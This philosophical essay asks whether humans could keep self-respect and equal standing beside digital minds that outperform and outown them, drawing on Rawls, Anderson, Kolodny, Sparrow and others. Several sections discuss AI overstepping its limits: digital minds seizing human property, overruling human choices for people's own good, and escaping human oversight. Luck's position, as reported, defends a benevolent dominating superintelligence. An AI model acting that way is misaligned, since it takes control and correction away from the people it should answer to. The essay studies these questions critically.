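People can lose faith in what they do without envying anyone. Chess players, Go players and mathematicians have watched machines overtake the best of them, and their reactions are some of the closest evidence we have of how humans might feel beside digital minds that did nearly everything better. But this evidence only concerns achievement, since no player or mathematician has had to live beside a machine that was wealthy or had authority over them.

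### What Rawls and Schemmel mean by self-respect

Rawls says in section 67 of *A Theory of Justice* that people who respect themselves are convinced that their plan of life is worth carrying out, and are confident that they can carry it out, so far as that is up to them. Primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, and Rawls thinks self-respect may be the most important of them. Without it, people see no point in doing anything, or they see the point but can't bring themselves to try.

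According to Rawls, two things support the belief that one's life plan is worthwhile. First, the plan should make demands on one's abilities, because people enjoy using abilities they have developed, and enjoy it more as those abilities become more refined. Rawls calls this the Aristotelian Principle and gives the example that people who can play both chess and draughts usually prefer chess. Second, people need others whom they esteem to appreciate what they do. Rawls thinks that belonging to one association that offers this appreciation is normally enough, and that its members need not be very good at what they do by any absolute standard.

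People don't need to be the best at chess to enjoy it. The game is just as complex as it was before programs could beat every human, so a club player can enjoy it for the same reasons. Appreciation of good human play seems more fragile, because people might stop admiring it once a phone could do better.

Christian Schemmel divides self-respect differently in *Justice and Egalitarian Relations* (2021), which Floris discusses in *Egalitarian Relations, Unequal Distributions, and Functioning Self-Respect* (2023). People with "standing" self-respect are convinced of their own worth and of how they are entitled to be treated. People with "standards" self-respect are convinced that they can form and carry out valuable projects. Losing to a machine mainly threatens standards self-respect. A mathematician who decided her work had become pointless could still be certain that nobody was entitled to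 push in front of her in a queue.

Relational egalitarians often argue that unequal relations are wrong because they undermine self-respect. Schemmel doesn't think this explains what is wrong with every unequal relation. Domination can clearly undermine self-respect, and so can pervasive norms that rank some people below others. But properly functioning self-respect is robust, so people who have it can suffer an injustice, or receive less esteem than a colleague, without losing their sense of worth.

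Floris objects that it is hard to say which inequalities a robust person should be able to withstand. He imagines Katie, a company director whose chair praises the other directors at a meeting and ignores her. One such meeting shouldn't shake her confidence, but years of them might. She would be more vulnerable if her husband also dismissed her opinions at home.

Losing to a program that only plays Go is like having one bad meeting, since the defeated players can still be good teachers or cooks. Digital minds that were better at everything would be more like the chair and the husband combined. Katie can also keep her confidence by remembering that she is as able as the other directors, but humans who were worse at everything would need some other reason to think their projects worthwhile.

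### Games with the machines left out

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match, but people kept playing chess. Gukesh Dommaraju, born nine years after Kasparov's defeat, won the world title in 2024 at the age of 18, in a match with a prize fund of $2.5 million. In December 2022 Chess.com announced that it had 100 million members.

These figures are evidence against the idea that people abandon an activity once machines do it better, but we can learn little from them about self-respect. Many of the accounts must be idle, and the pandemic and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit* had brought many new players to the game.

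Competitions can exclude machines, which helps human players keep their self-respect. A chess player who consults a program during a tournament game is cheating, and the world champion is the best human player, even though programs play better. Programs have still changed chess. Players use them to prepare openings, and spectators can look up the best move while the grandmasters are still thinking.

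The most famous case is the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost four games out of five to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. The article *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?* reports that he had predicted he would win. He submitted his retirement letter in November 2019, aged 36, after winning 18 international and 32 domestic tournaments (American Go E-Journal, 2019). He explained that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". CNN (2019) reported that he attributed his single win to a probable bug in AlphaGo's code. On a later television show, which The Asia Business Daily covered, he put it down to luck.

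AlphaGo had not taken Lee's place in any tournament, and he could have kept trying to be the best human player, but that was apparently not enough for him. In Rawls's terms, his plan may have been to be the best player, human or machine. AlphaGo made that plan impossible, though he could still have pursued a plan of playing Go well.

But Lee has also described a loss that had less to do with his own rank. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he told *The New York Times*, eight years after the match, that he had stopped playing because he could no longer enjoy the game. He said people used to be in awe of creativity, originality and innovation, but much of that had vanished since the arrival of AI.

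Human players' moves seem to have become more original. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chances of winning compared with the program's own choice. Human decisions improved markedly after such programs appeared. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and these moves became better on average.

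Lee and Shin et al. could both be right, because they describe different things. Professionals had a more demanding game to master than before, which satisfies the Aristotelian Principle. But audiences may admire a brilliant move less if they suspect the player learned it from a program, or if a program has just shown them a better one. Players can therefore improve while losing some of the admiration that made them proud of their play.

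### Theorems that need proving only once

Mathematicians can't exclude machines as chess players do, because once anyone has proved a theorem, it is no longer an open problem for anyone else. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes an extreme case from November 2026. Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that two classes of computational problems, VP and VNP, are different, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later. A human mathematician who had spent ten years on the problem could still finish, but would only be giving another proof of a known result.

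Earlier that autumn, on 8 September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, who no longer expects to prove any theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told some 150 students and staff at Berkeley that the profession the students were training for might not exist when they graduated. The audience responded with anger and frustration.

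On 11 September Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems and do not complain of being beaten, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When a human solved a famous problem, it was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify the solution for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also choose problems mainly to develop their students' skills. The medallists fear that a stream of rapid answers will cut these processes short. They also think AI's ideas will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and pass them on.

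If the medallists are right about the purpose of mathematics, it is more like chess than it looks, because each person has to understand a theorem for themselves even after someone has proved it. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, gives an example in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes, unaware that Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier. Euler's proof did not lessen what Gowers learned from trying. He failed, but he discovered a rule about the differences between successive powers, and later understood the topic much better than he would have if a teacher had simply explained it.

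Gowers nevertheless rejects the declaration's account of what mathematicians are for. He thinks they fall along a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He counts himself in the second group and does not want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, also did not sign the declaration. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so. A mathematician like that has lost much more than one who wants to understand. Tsimerman has temporarily stepped away from mathematics to work for Google DeepMind, and Plus Magazine reports that he ended his medal lecture by saying that some version of mathematics will be lost and "it's ok to grieve that".

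Even if solving problems differs from understanding them, humans may not keep their role in mathematical discovery for long. David Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that proving theorems is not always the hard part of a mathematician's job. In one example from his own work, the proof was straightforward, and the effort went into sensing that something like the theorem should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to state. But Tsimerman expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at proposing conjectures and definitions as well, which would leave humans mostly learning mathematics rather than creating it.

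That might still be a worthwhile life. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that it may take a whole community of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. The University of Edinburgh quotes a mathematician who compares mathematical ideas to children, and who does not use AI to think about their ideas, just as they would not want it to educate their children.

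Credit is harder to replace. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, lists among the discipline's values that specific authors take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness. It warns that models trained on published work often fail to cite the people whose work they use. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that by November, OpenAI was signing papers as a company and Anthropic was naming its model Claude as an author. In Rawls's terms, the dispute concerns the appreciation of one's peers, much of which has come to mathematicians from having their names on theorems.

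Some of the distress of 2026 would not carry over to comfortable humans living beside digital minds. Juhász admits that he and his colleagues fear for their jobs, and complains that public statements often confuse this fear with the question of what mathematics is for. Humans with 80 times today's average income would not depend on a salary, though they could still miss being needed, as Aaronson seems to.

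In Reich and Teeny's experiments, people with no career at stake gained creative confidence from comparing themselves with AI. This gain apparently depended on thinking AI less capable, so it is unlikely to last when people know that a machine is better. To stay confident beside digital minds, humans will need a basis for confidence other than being more capable.

### Anderson on joint production

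People who are outperformed can still be useful. Most people are not the best at their jobs, but society needs them to do those jobs anyway. Anderson bases part of her case for equality on this fact. She asks us to see the economy as a system of joint production, in which everyone makes every product together, rather than as a set of Robinson Crusoes who each produce things alone and then trade them. A surgeon's work depends on the people who raised and taught her, grew her food and cleaned the operating theatre.

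People in less skilled jobs also free others to make better use of their talents. Anderson points out that corporate executives could not make so many lucrative deals if they had to answer their own telephones. High earners therefore can't claim to have produced their share by themselves, and have no grounds for looking down on the receptionist. Joint production is only part of Anderson's basis for equal standing, which she rests on moral agency, but it explains why people who do humble work can meet everyone else as contributors to a shared enterprise, not as dependants.

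The receptionist's position would be much weaker in an economy of digital minds. Suppose one of them works ten thousand times as fast as a human. A human who does an hour of work for it saves it about a third of a second, and explaining the task would probably take longer. Human help would then slow production down. Digital minds might accept the help out of kindness, but it would no longer free them for other work.

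Part of the argument would still hold, because humans would have contributed in the past. The Fields medallists note that AI systems build on a vast body of earlier human work, so on Anderson's picture humanity would be among the producers of whatever digital minds made with it. Over time, however, fewer living people would have had a part in that work. A human born in 2200, for example, would have written none of the books that the first digital minds learned from.

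One might answer that an ancestor doesn't have to keep contributing, but being looked after as an ancestor isn't the same as being an equal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has been a legal person since 2017 and which local Māori regard as an ancestor. On the paper's account, the river has already done its duty by existing and by shaping the lives of the people around it, and those people owe it guardianship in return. Leibo and colleagues imagine humans coming to see an old AI this way, and digital minds could take the same view of humans. But the river doesn't vote, and its guardians speak for it. Digital minds could likewise honour humans as ancestors and look after them very well without giving them a say in anything.

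Humans would also go on contributing to one another's lives by bringing up children, coaching football teams and sitting with the dying. This could still fairly be called joint production, and it would give them reason to treat one another as equals. Digital minds would have no such reason to treat humans as equals, because they would take no part in this production and get little from it.

The part of Anderson's case that holds up best is moral agency. A human who produced nothing of use to digital minds could still keep promises, obey fair laws, object to unfair ones and give reasons for their conduct. These abilities would still support humans' claim to equal standing, but humans could no longer argue that the system couldn't run without them. That seems a loss, since many people find it easier to respect someone they depend on.

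Why humans contributed so little would also matter. Floris reports that Schemmel borrows an example from Thomas Pogge in which a group goes without a vital nutrient. In one version, the law forbids them to buy food that contains it. In another, the law allows sellers to turn them away, and in the mildest, they have a treatable genetic defect that institutions leave untreated. The group is equally deprived in each version, but Schemmel thinks the injustice is worse where institutions express hostility or contempt. Similarly, a journal does no wrong when it rejects a human's theorem because a machine has already proved it, but a rule that no human may submit a theorem would be an insult, even if no human had a new one to submit.

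### Self-respect without being the best

A sufficientarian can accept nearly all of this and still say that humans have no complaint about being outperformed. On this view, people are entitled to enough self-respect, and they can have enough without matching the best, provided they have equal basic rights and belong to some community that values what they do. Grandmasters could beat nearly every chess player long before computers could. Most people have never been the best in the world at anything, yet they don't usually think their lives are pointless.

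This reply is convincing about achievement. Lee and Tsimerman have lost something that mattered to them, but someone who plans to come first has no right to demand that others stay behind. If a young rival had overtaken Lee, nobody would have owed him compensation. The same seems true if the rival is a program or a digital mind that won fairly.

Still, a government cannot simply supply a community that values human work. The members have to admire each other's work, which might be difficult if they knew that any digital mind could do it better in a moment. Chess suggests that people can manage this when they enjoy the contest itself. Mathematics is less encouraging, because so much of the admiration went to whoever proved a result first. Mathematicians may come to admire good teachers and expositors more, as the medallists would probably like, but after only a few months it is too early to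 tell.

Floris's objection also applies here. A human might cope with being outperformed at work because they sing in a choir, and with being outperformed in the choir because they have a happy family. If digital minds were also better singers and more patient parents, each of these consolations would be weaker. Humans could protect some of them by reserving some activities for humans, as chess tournaments do. They could also learn to care less about how they compare with others. The sufficientarian can recommend both without asking digital minds to give up wealth or perform worse at anything.

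The phrase "equal basic rights" is a much larger concession to relational egalitarians. Rawls relies on small associations to sustain people's self-respect, but only in a society whose members are also equal citizens. Humans living among digital minds would need the same basic rights as those minds, including an equal say in the laws, and not only the same rights as one another. Otherwise the members of a choir could sing well and admire one another's voices but still need a digital mind's permission to rehearse.

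## The kind master: Robert Sparrow's case of humans as pets

Suppose humans had to ask digital minds for permission, even for a choir to rehearse, and the digital minds always agreed immediately. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that these humans would still be unfree.

Sparrow starts with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Minsky thought that if computers ever took over, humans would live only as long as the machines allowed, and that with luck the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than ours at nearly everything, hope to make it friendly, so that it looks after human interests. Sparrow thinks that if they succeeded, we would be the pets Minsky described. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024), a direct reply to Sparrow, however,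 quotes Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak as looking forward to being the family pet.

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an old tradition called republicanism. Republicans think people can be unfree even if nobody stops them from doing what they want, whereas a more familiar view counts such people as free. The usual republican example is a slave with a kindly master who never interferes but could start at any time, and the slave could do nothing to prevent it. *Digital Domination* (2025) adds that the slave will probably adjust his conduct to suit the master, who therefore controls him without doing anything.

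Pettit concludes that freedom is the absence of domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the interferer's will, and nothing forces the interferer to respect the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see those interests. A tax need not be arbitrary in this sense if citizens can challenge it and vote out the government that imposed it. Sparrow's argument then goes as follows:

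1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. Power over people is arbitrary unless they can effectively contest it. With a government, their last resort is to overthrow it.
3. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
4. So a superintelligence would dominate humans, however kindly it treated them.

Sparrow argues that even if a friendly machine asked humans what they wanted and did exactly that, only its own wishes would keep it obedient. Engineers could perhaps design digital minds to want to respect the human share, but humans would remain at the mercy of any digital mind that could still take that share if its wishes changed. Sparrow admits that a superintelligence guaranteed never to want to harm humans pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He thinks humans would be free only if it were unable to act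 against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a machine.

He also applies Pettit's eyeball test, which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects humans to fail it because they would pander to the superintelligence, much as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real risk, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

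The third premise concerns power, which a super-beneficiary need not have. It might be no cleverer than a human but enjoy everything a thousand times as much. A trillion such minds, with no weapons and no say in human affairs, would not dominate anybody. Comfortable humans can therefore make Sparrow's complaint only if the digital minds' abilities or possessions give them power over human lives.

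### Power, authority and regard

Niko Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order* (2023) gives a different account of what such humans could object to. Kolodny thinks each of us has a claim not to stand beneath another individual in a social hierarchy. He separates this from claims to improvement, which ask others to make our lives better, and from claims against invasion, which protect our bodies and perhaps our property. Wilson's (2024) review of the book, also titled *The Pecking Order*, explains why Kolodny needs the extra claim. Even an ideal state that satisfied every claim to improvement and used force only when justified would place some people above the rest. Humans could make much the same objection to a future in which they had plenty and nobody attacked them.

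On Kolodny's account, hierarchies consist of inequalities in power, authority and regard. Digital minds would have superior power if they could cut off a human town's electricity and the town could do nothing comparable to them. They would have superior authority if humans had to obey digital judges and planning officers but never gave digital minds orders. Regard covers respect, courtesy and willingness to serve someone's interests.

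Someone can receive less regard without being any less safe. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) gives the example of a law that sets harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on White people than for assaults on Black people, although both deter equally well. A law that punished destroying a digital mind more severely than murdering a human would raise the same worry. Digital minds might defend it by saying that they had more happiness to lose, or a higher moral status. The happiness defense seems weak, since we don't give murderers longer sentences for killing happier people.

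People can also be inferiors without having a master. Kolodny distinguishes having power over someone from having more power than they have. In one of his cases, drivers give lifts to White hitchhikers but not to Black ones. Refusing a lift does not interfere with anyone's choice, yet White people can get around more easily. Humans would be in a similar position if digital officials and doctors always dealt with digital minds first. This could happen without ill will. Threet (2019), in *Relational Egalitarianism and Informal Social Interaction*, argues that innocuous private choices, such as where to live and whom to befriend, can add up to severe gaps in power, status and influence. Digital minds that think thousands of times faster than people might choose each other's company because they find us slow.

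Kolodny doesn't object to every inequality of these kinds. Passengers, for example, have to obey flight attendants only on the plane. He lists several factors that make an inequality less objectionable or even unobjectionable, and a guaranteed share of resources would provide some of them.

| What softens the inequality | Ordinary example | Humans with a guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| It is brief | A single encounter with a stranger | Missing, if the arrangement is permanent |
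| People can escape it | Leaving a job at little cost | They could leave any employer, but perhaps not the government |
| It covers only certain matters | A teacher's authority over students | Depends on how much of life digital minds regulate |
| The parties are equals in some other relationship | An employer and employee who are fellow citizens | Requires common citizenship |
| Officials have no more discretion than their job needs | A clerk who pays pensions by a fixed formula | Easy to provide for the share itself |
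| Everyone has equal influence over decisions | One person, one vote | Possible, though humans could lose every vote |

Money helps most by letting people leave relationships in which others have power over them. Kolodny describes a boss who tells an employee to wash the boss's car or be fired. A human whose share provided a generous income for life could refuse, so the share would remove one of the most common ways people come under someone else's power, though it would not let anyone escape the power of the state.

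The last row has a surprising consequence because Kolodny holds that only individuals can be superior or inferior to one another. If every human and every digital mind had one vote, no individual would have more formal power than any other, even if the digital majority won every time. Humans could still complain that the majority neglected their interests, but perhaps not that anyone outranked them. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, raises the doubt that choosing a master together with a million fellow bondsmen does little to relieve one's servitude. As Sharp reads him, Kolodny can answer that equal influence works only alongside other factors, such as regular elections and limits on officials' discretion.

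A sufficientarian could ask how inferiority harms people who have everything else. Sharp points out that Kolodny never says which human interest it damages. Kolodny defends his view indirectly, arguing that without claims against inferiority we can't fully explain why discrimination and corruption are wrong, or why even a just state needs a justification. Sharp finds this powerful but inconclusive, because someone could give up some of those convictions instead. But a sufficientarian who did so merely to dismiss the humans' complaint would be giving up a lot.

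### Does owning nearly everything bring control?

One of Scanlon's objections to inequality is that it gives some people control over others' lives. The very rich can often decide what gets produced, what jobs are available and what a town is like to live in, and they can buy political power. O'Neill adds that inequality makes people servile. Neither objection applies to a fortune that affects nobody else.

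Wealth and control can each exist without the other. In the lecture *A Dual Equilibrium Model of Psychologically Sustainable Social Contracts*, Anderson calls state communist societies grossly inegalitarian however equally they distribute resources, because party leaders dominate everyone else. A child who inherits a factory, on the other hand, may own all of it but have no say in how it is run until the trustees hand it over. Digital minds might similarly own 99.99 percent of everything without having any say over human lives, if what they owned were, for example, distant stars.

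Everyday control depends on who owns the things humans need. Imagine a town that gets its electricity, medicine and network access from one digital mind. Everyone has plenty of money, but people will be careful about what they say about the supplier because it could close the hospital. Now suppose the human share includes the power station and the hospital. Digital minds still own 99.99 percent, but this supplier has lost most of its control over the town. Humans who want independence should therefore care about what they own as well as how much.

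The town would still need the digital minds to respect its property. If they decided to seize the power station, they would presumably win, because they would have 9,999 times the town's resources. O'Neill thinks it is a deep fact about societies that people cannot escape domination and servility without substantial equality in what they have. Kolodny, according to Sharp, wants substantial limits on inequality of wealth because wealth converts into influence. Both generalise from human societies, where the rich often want other people's labour or votes. Digital minds might want neither, but on Pettit's definition the ability to interfere is enough for domination, whether or not anyone wants to use it. Owning nearly everything need not give digital minds day-to-day control, but it would probably let them take control unless something stopped them.

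### Laws that humans could not enforce alone

The law might stop them. Citizens of any modern state live under a government much stronger than they are, but republicans don't think this makes them slaves, as long as the law binds the government and people can challenge it. Perhaps humans could live beside digital minds on the same terms.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) tests this idea on an imaginary superintelligence with a limited job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions may suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its authority periodically. Rost also assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job. He argues that it would still dominate humans, because a legal right to override it is worth little if nobody can use that right in practice.

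He compares this with a central bank. Legislators can see whether the bank has met its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them. These checks are fairly independent, so legislators can still question and replace the leaders of a secretive bank. With a superintelligence the checks would weaken together, because each depends on overseers being able to judge the system's work. Humans might also voluntarily hand over more powers, in a series of votes that each seemed sensible, because it did every job better than they could. Rost thinks cleverer institutions would not be enough to solve the problem of domination, and that philosophers would first have to work out what it means to contest the decisions of something permanently far more capable than oneself.

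Protecting the human share seems easier than overseeing Rost's superintelligence. People can notice that a payment is late or that someone has taken over their house without understanding how a digital mind thinks. Rost suggests limiting such an authority to areas where people can judge it by results, and basic rights mostly fit that description. Humans could tell when a digital mind had violated their rights, but they would lack the strength to do anything about it.

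Other digital minds might have that strength. Rost's imaginary case contains only one superintelligence, and he allows that several could check one another. People already depend on this kind of protection. A frail 80-year-old can't fight off a young burglar, but the police and the neighbours may be able to.

Dorothea Gädeke uses this point to narrow the idea of domination. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) defends her work. A mugger who catches someone alone in a park has only opportunistic power, which disappears when another person turns up. A man who attacks a woman in a sexist society may have robust power, because social norms support it. Gädeke counts only robust power as domination, so on her view a digital mind would not dominate a human if other digital minds would reliably stop it from harming that human.

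Sparrow could reply that humans would only have exchanged one master for many, since they would now need the goodwill of the other digital minds. But that reply may imply that everyone already has a master. Wilson reports Kolodny's objection that other people inevitably have the power to interfere with us, especially if they act together. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people and no army, could not hold off Switzerland or Austria, yet few would call its citizens slaves of the Swiss.

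Luck notes that Pettit treats freedom from domination as a matter of degree. A relational sufficientarian can therefore say that humans need enough protection from arbitrary power, even if that protection is incomplete. Liechtenstein probably has enough protection by that standard.

Whether humans would have enough depends a good deal on how much the digital minds had in common. Liechtenstein benefits from a general rule against annexing small countries, which many other countries want to keep because it protects them too. If the digital minds were all copies of a few originals, or if they would all gain from taking away the human share, perhaps none would have a selfish reason to object. Humans would be safer if some digital minds were much weaker than others, because the weaker ones would also need a rule against taking property from the weak.

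### Overruling humans for their own good

A digital mind might respect human property and still want to stop humans from making foolish choices. In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. He imagined a future in which most people had enhanced their minds and a minority had not. He argued that the majority could be justified in restricting the minority's liberties for the minority's own good, as people today restrict the liberties of adults they judge incompetent.

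This argument works best if competence means keeping up with everyone else, but we usually require only that people understand what they are doing well enough. People don't lose the right to manage their savings when a brilliant economist moves in next door. The arrival of digital minds would not make any human less able to meet that standard.

But "well enough" depends on how complicated the world is. If digital minds rewrote every financial contract so that no human could follow it, humans might become incompetent to sign one. The digital minds could then use this incompetence as a plausible excuse to take over human affairs, even though they had caused it. It would be fairer to keep some contracts that humans can read.

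Even someone incapable of error would not automatically have the right to give orders. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer legitimate authority from superior knowledge. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, but not let it determine the sentence. A digital doctor could likewise tell a 70-year-old that her next climb has a 3 percent chance of killing her, and leave the decision to her. She might also decide always to follow the doctor's advice. Under Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which Rost discusses, the doctor could even be a legitimate authority for her if obeying it helped her do what she already had reason to do. But she would have to be able to judge its record, and Rost doubts that people could judge the record of a superintelligence clever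 enough to shape the measures they used.

Luck defends a kind master more boldly. He points out that Sparrow's argument seems to give us a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since God could interfere with anybody and no one could overthrow him. Many people would rather reject one of the argument's premises, and Luck rejects the premise that we should want as much freedom as possible.

Luck imagines humans who become decadent and attack alien civilisations to protect their own luxury. In one future, a superintelligence that can't act against human interests lets them destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In another, the superintelligence can act against human interests and stops them. Luck prefers the second and concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, under a dominator who leaves us as free as possible but steps in when that is right.

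The second future is clearly better, but mainly because of what happens to the aliens. A republican can agree that someone should prevent a massacre and still ask that whoever does so be answerable to others. The example doesn't support overruling a human's choice about a mountain. Luck also isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

Luck also appeals to parenthood. Anca Gheaus argues that parents inevitably dominate their children, and that removing this power would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy. She thinks parents should dominate their children only as much as those goods require. Digital minds would struggle to meet her standard, because comfortable humans can feed, house and love one another without anyone having uncontrolled power over them. Children also grow up, and a mother who still chose her 40-year-old son's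 friends would wrong him even if she chose well. Luck acknowledges this difference and doesn't claim that adults are too immature to govern themselves.

### Islands and shared institutions

Humans might avoid having superiors by keeping away from digital minds altogether. Kolodny says a hermit has no master. According to Icardi, Kolodny thinks a hierarchy requires that people interact or belong to a common society.

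If the people of two islands, one comfortable and the other extremely rich, have never heard of each other, a distributive egalitarian might object to the gap, but nobody on either island looks up to or gives way to anyone on the other. The rich islanders might then discover the comfortable ones and build a navy that could conquer them, but stay at home. Philosophers discuss a similar case about a gentle giant who could control a village but retires to a nearby hill to leave it alone. As Icardi explains, republicans generally say the giant still dominates the villagers, while Kolodny denies that they are his inferiors. Kolodny's verdict seems closer to how the villagers would live, since they may have reason to fear the giant but don't have to defer to him.

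Whether relational egalitarians can object to how one party treats another depends on what counts as a social relation. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice and an Account...*, describe a racist nurse who insults a paralysed Black patient. The patient can't reply or do anything to the nurse. If a social relation required each party to be able to act on the other, relational egalitarians could not object to the insult, so it must sometimes be enough that only one can. On one version of this view, the mere ability to dominate someone creates a social relation. The giant would then have a social relation with the villagers after all, and humans could avoid one with digital minds only by moving out of their reach.

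Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen also describe a case of Kolodny's in which several people hunt rabbits together, and some of them run off for good with an unfair share. The thieves have wronged the others, but Kolodny sees no hierarchy between the two groups because they have no further dealings. Similarly, if digital minds took almost everything and left for another galaxy, humans might have a complaint about the theft but not about being ranked below the digital minds.

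Most people who share a country never meet either, but they can still be unequal. In *Relational Egalitarianism is Not about Egalitarian Relationships*, on the Blog of the APA, Tim Sommers observes that a person can recognise at most about 1,500 faces, while the United States has some 330 million citizens. Those citizens are still related as fellow voters and taxpayers. If relational equality applied only to people who knew each other, it would not apply to any modern state. If one constitution governed both islands and gave each rich islander two votes and everyone else one, the islands would contain a hierarchy even if no boat ever crossed between them.

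The comfortable islanders need not know about it, either. Valliere argues in *Hierarchy and Anarchy* that unequal power and authority can be objectionable even when nobody recognises them. People who discovered that others had secretly been ruling them would also complain about the years before they found out.

A guaranteed share makes it hard for humans to live like the unknown islanders, because the guarantee is a shared institution. Someone has to work out what 0.01 percent of all resources comes to, pay it and settle disputes. If only digital minds do this, a human on a remote farm who has never met one is still subject to their decisions. Humans could avoid this dependence by taking land, power stations and other property in a single, final transfer. They would give up their claim on later growth and remain within reach of the giant, but they would no longer need anyone to approve their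 income. A sufficientarian could accept this as long as the property provided enough. A relational egalitarian might prefer it to a much larger allowance, unless humans had an equal say in running the office that paid it.

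## Animals under human rule, with humans in their place: what standing is owed to the less advanced?

Humans may have no claim to an equal say in running that office. Perhaps it would be enough for digital minds to respect humans while outranking them. If digital minds mattered more than humans, it isn't obvious why the two should stand as equals at all. People already rule over animals, which they think matter less, so one way to approach this possibility is to ask what standing humans owe animals, and then put humans in the animals' place. But it is simpler to begin by supposing that humans and digital minds are moral equals.

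### Standing that is high enough

Relational sufficientarians want everyone's standing to be high enough, but not necessarily equal. Bengtson and Nielsen, in *Relational Justice*, use Darwall's idea of recognition respect to explain what "high enough" could mean. People must treat one another as persons with dignity and accept that everyone's life matters as much as their own, but they need not treat one another as social equals. A digital mind could consider a human slow and ignorant, and expect the human to defer to it about physics, as long as it gave proper weight to the fact that the human was a person whose life mattered as much as its own.

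The view comes in three versions:

1. On the pattern-monist version, once everyone's standing is high enough, the inequalities of standing that remain are not unjust. This is the only version that relational egalitarians have to reject.
2. On the shift version, those inequalities may still be unjust, but the reasons for removing them change significantly in weight. Ending slavery, for example, would come well before ending snobbery.
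3. On the spheric version, how much standing is enough depends on the area of life. In elections, people may have enough only if they are equals, while in science one person can rank above another as an expert.

Bengtson and Nielsen think Casal's objection, that sufficientarians ignore gaps above the threshold, is much weaker when applied to standing. If nobody oppresses or discriminates against anybody, it makes little sense to say that one person has a hundred times the standing of another. This is less reassuring for digital minds, because such large gaps in speed and wealth between them and humans could make conversation or joint decisions impossible.

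### Two ways for a society to go wrong

Bengtson and Nielsen imagine a society whose members relate as equals and fully respect one another. It is about to change in one of two ways. In one future, people come to see everyone, including themselves, as beasts without dignity. In the other, they still regard one another as persons of equal moral status and take that into account when they act, but the cultural elite thinks everyone else uncultivated, highly educated people form intellectual communities that exclude the less educated, and the beautiful look down on the plain with pity.

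The society of snobs seems clearly better than the society of beasts. Bengtson and Nielsen think this is awkward for a strict relational egalitarian, because only the beasts relate as equals. An egalitarian who prefers the snobs seems to need a requirement that involves no comparison, such as that nobody may treat a person as less than a person. Anderson could reply that the beasts are not equals in her sense, since they don't try to justify their actions to one another. Bengtson and Nielsen would take this reply as a sign that she already accepts a sufficientarian requirement alongside her egalitarian one. They are probably right, but she can admit this without giving up much, because relational egalitarians never favored a society in which everyone treats everyone else with contempt.

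Now suppose that the snobs are digital minds and the people they look down on are human. On the pattern-monist version, the humans have no complaint of justice. On the shift version they may have one, though it is much less urgent than a slave's. On the spheric version, it depends on what the humans are left out of. Digital minds can reasonably leave humans out of a seminar on prime numbers held at a thousand times human speed, but not out of one in which they draft the laws.

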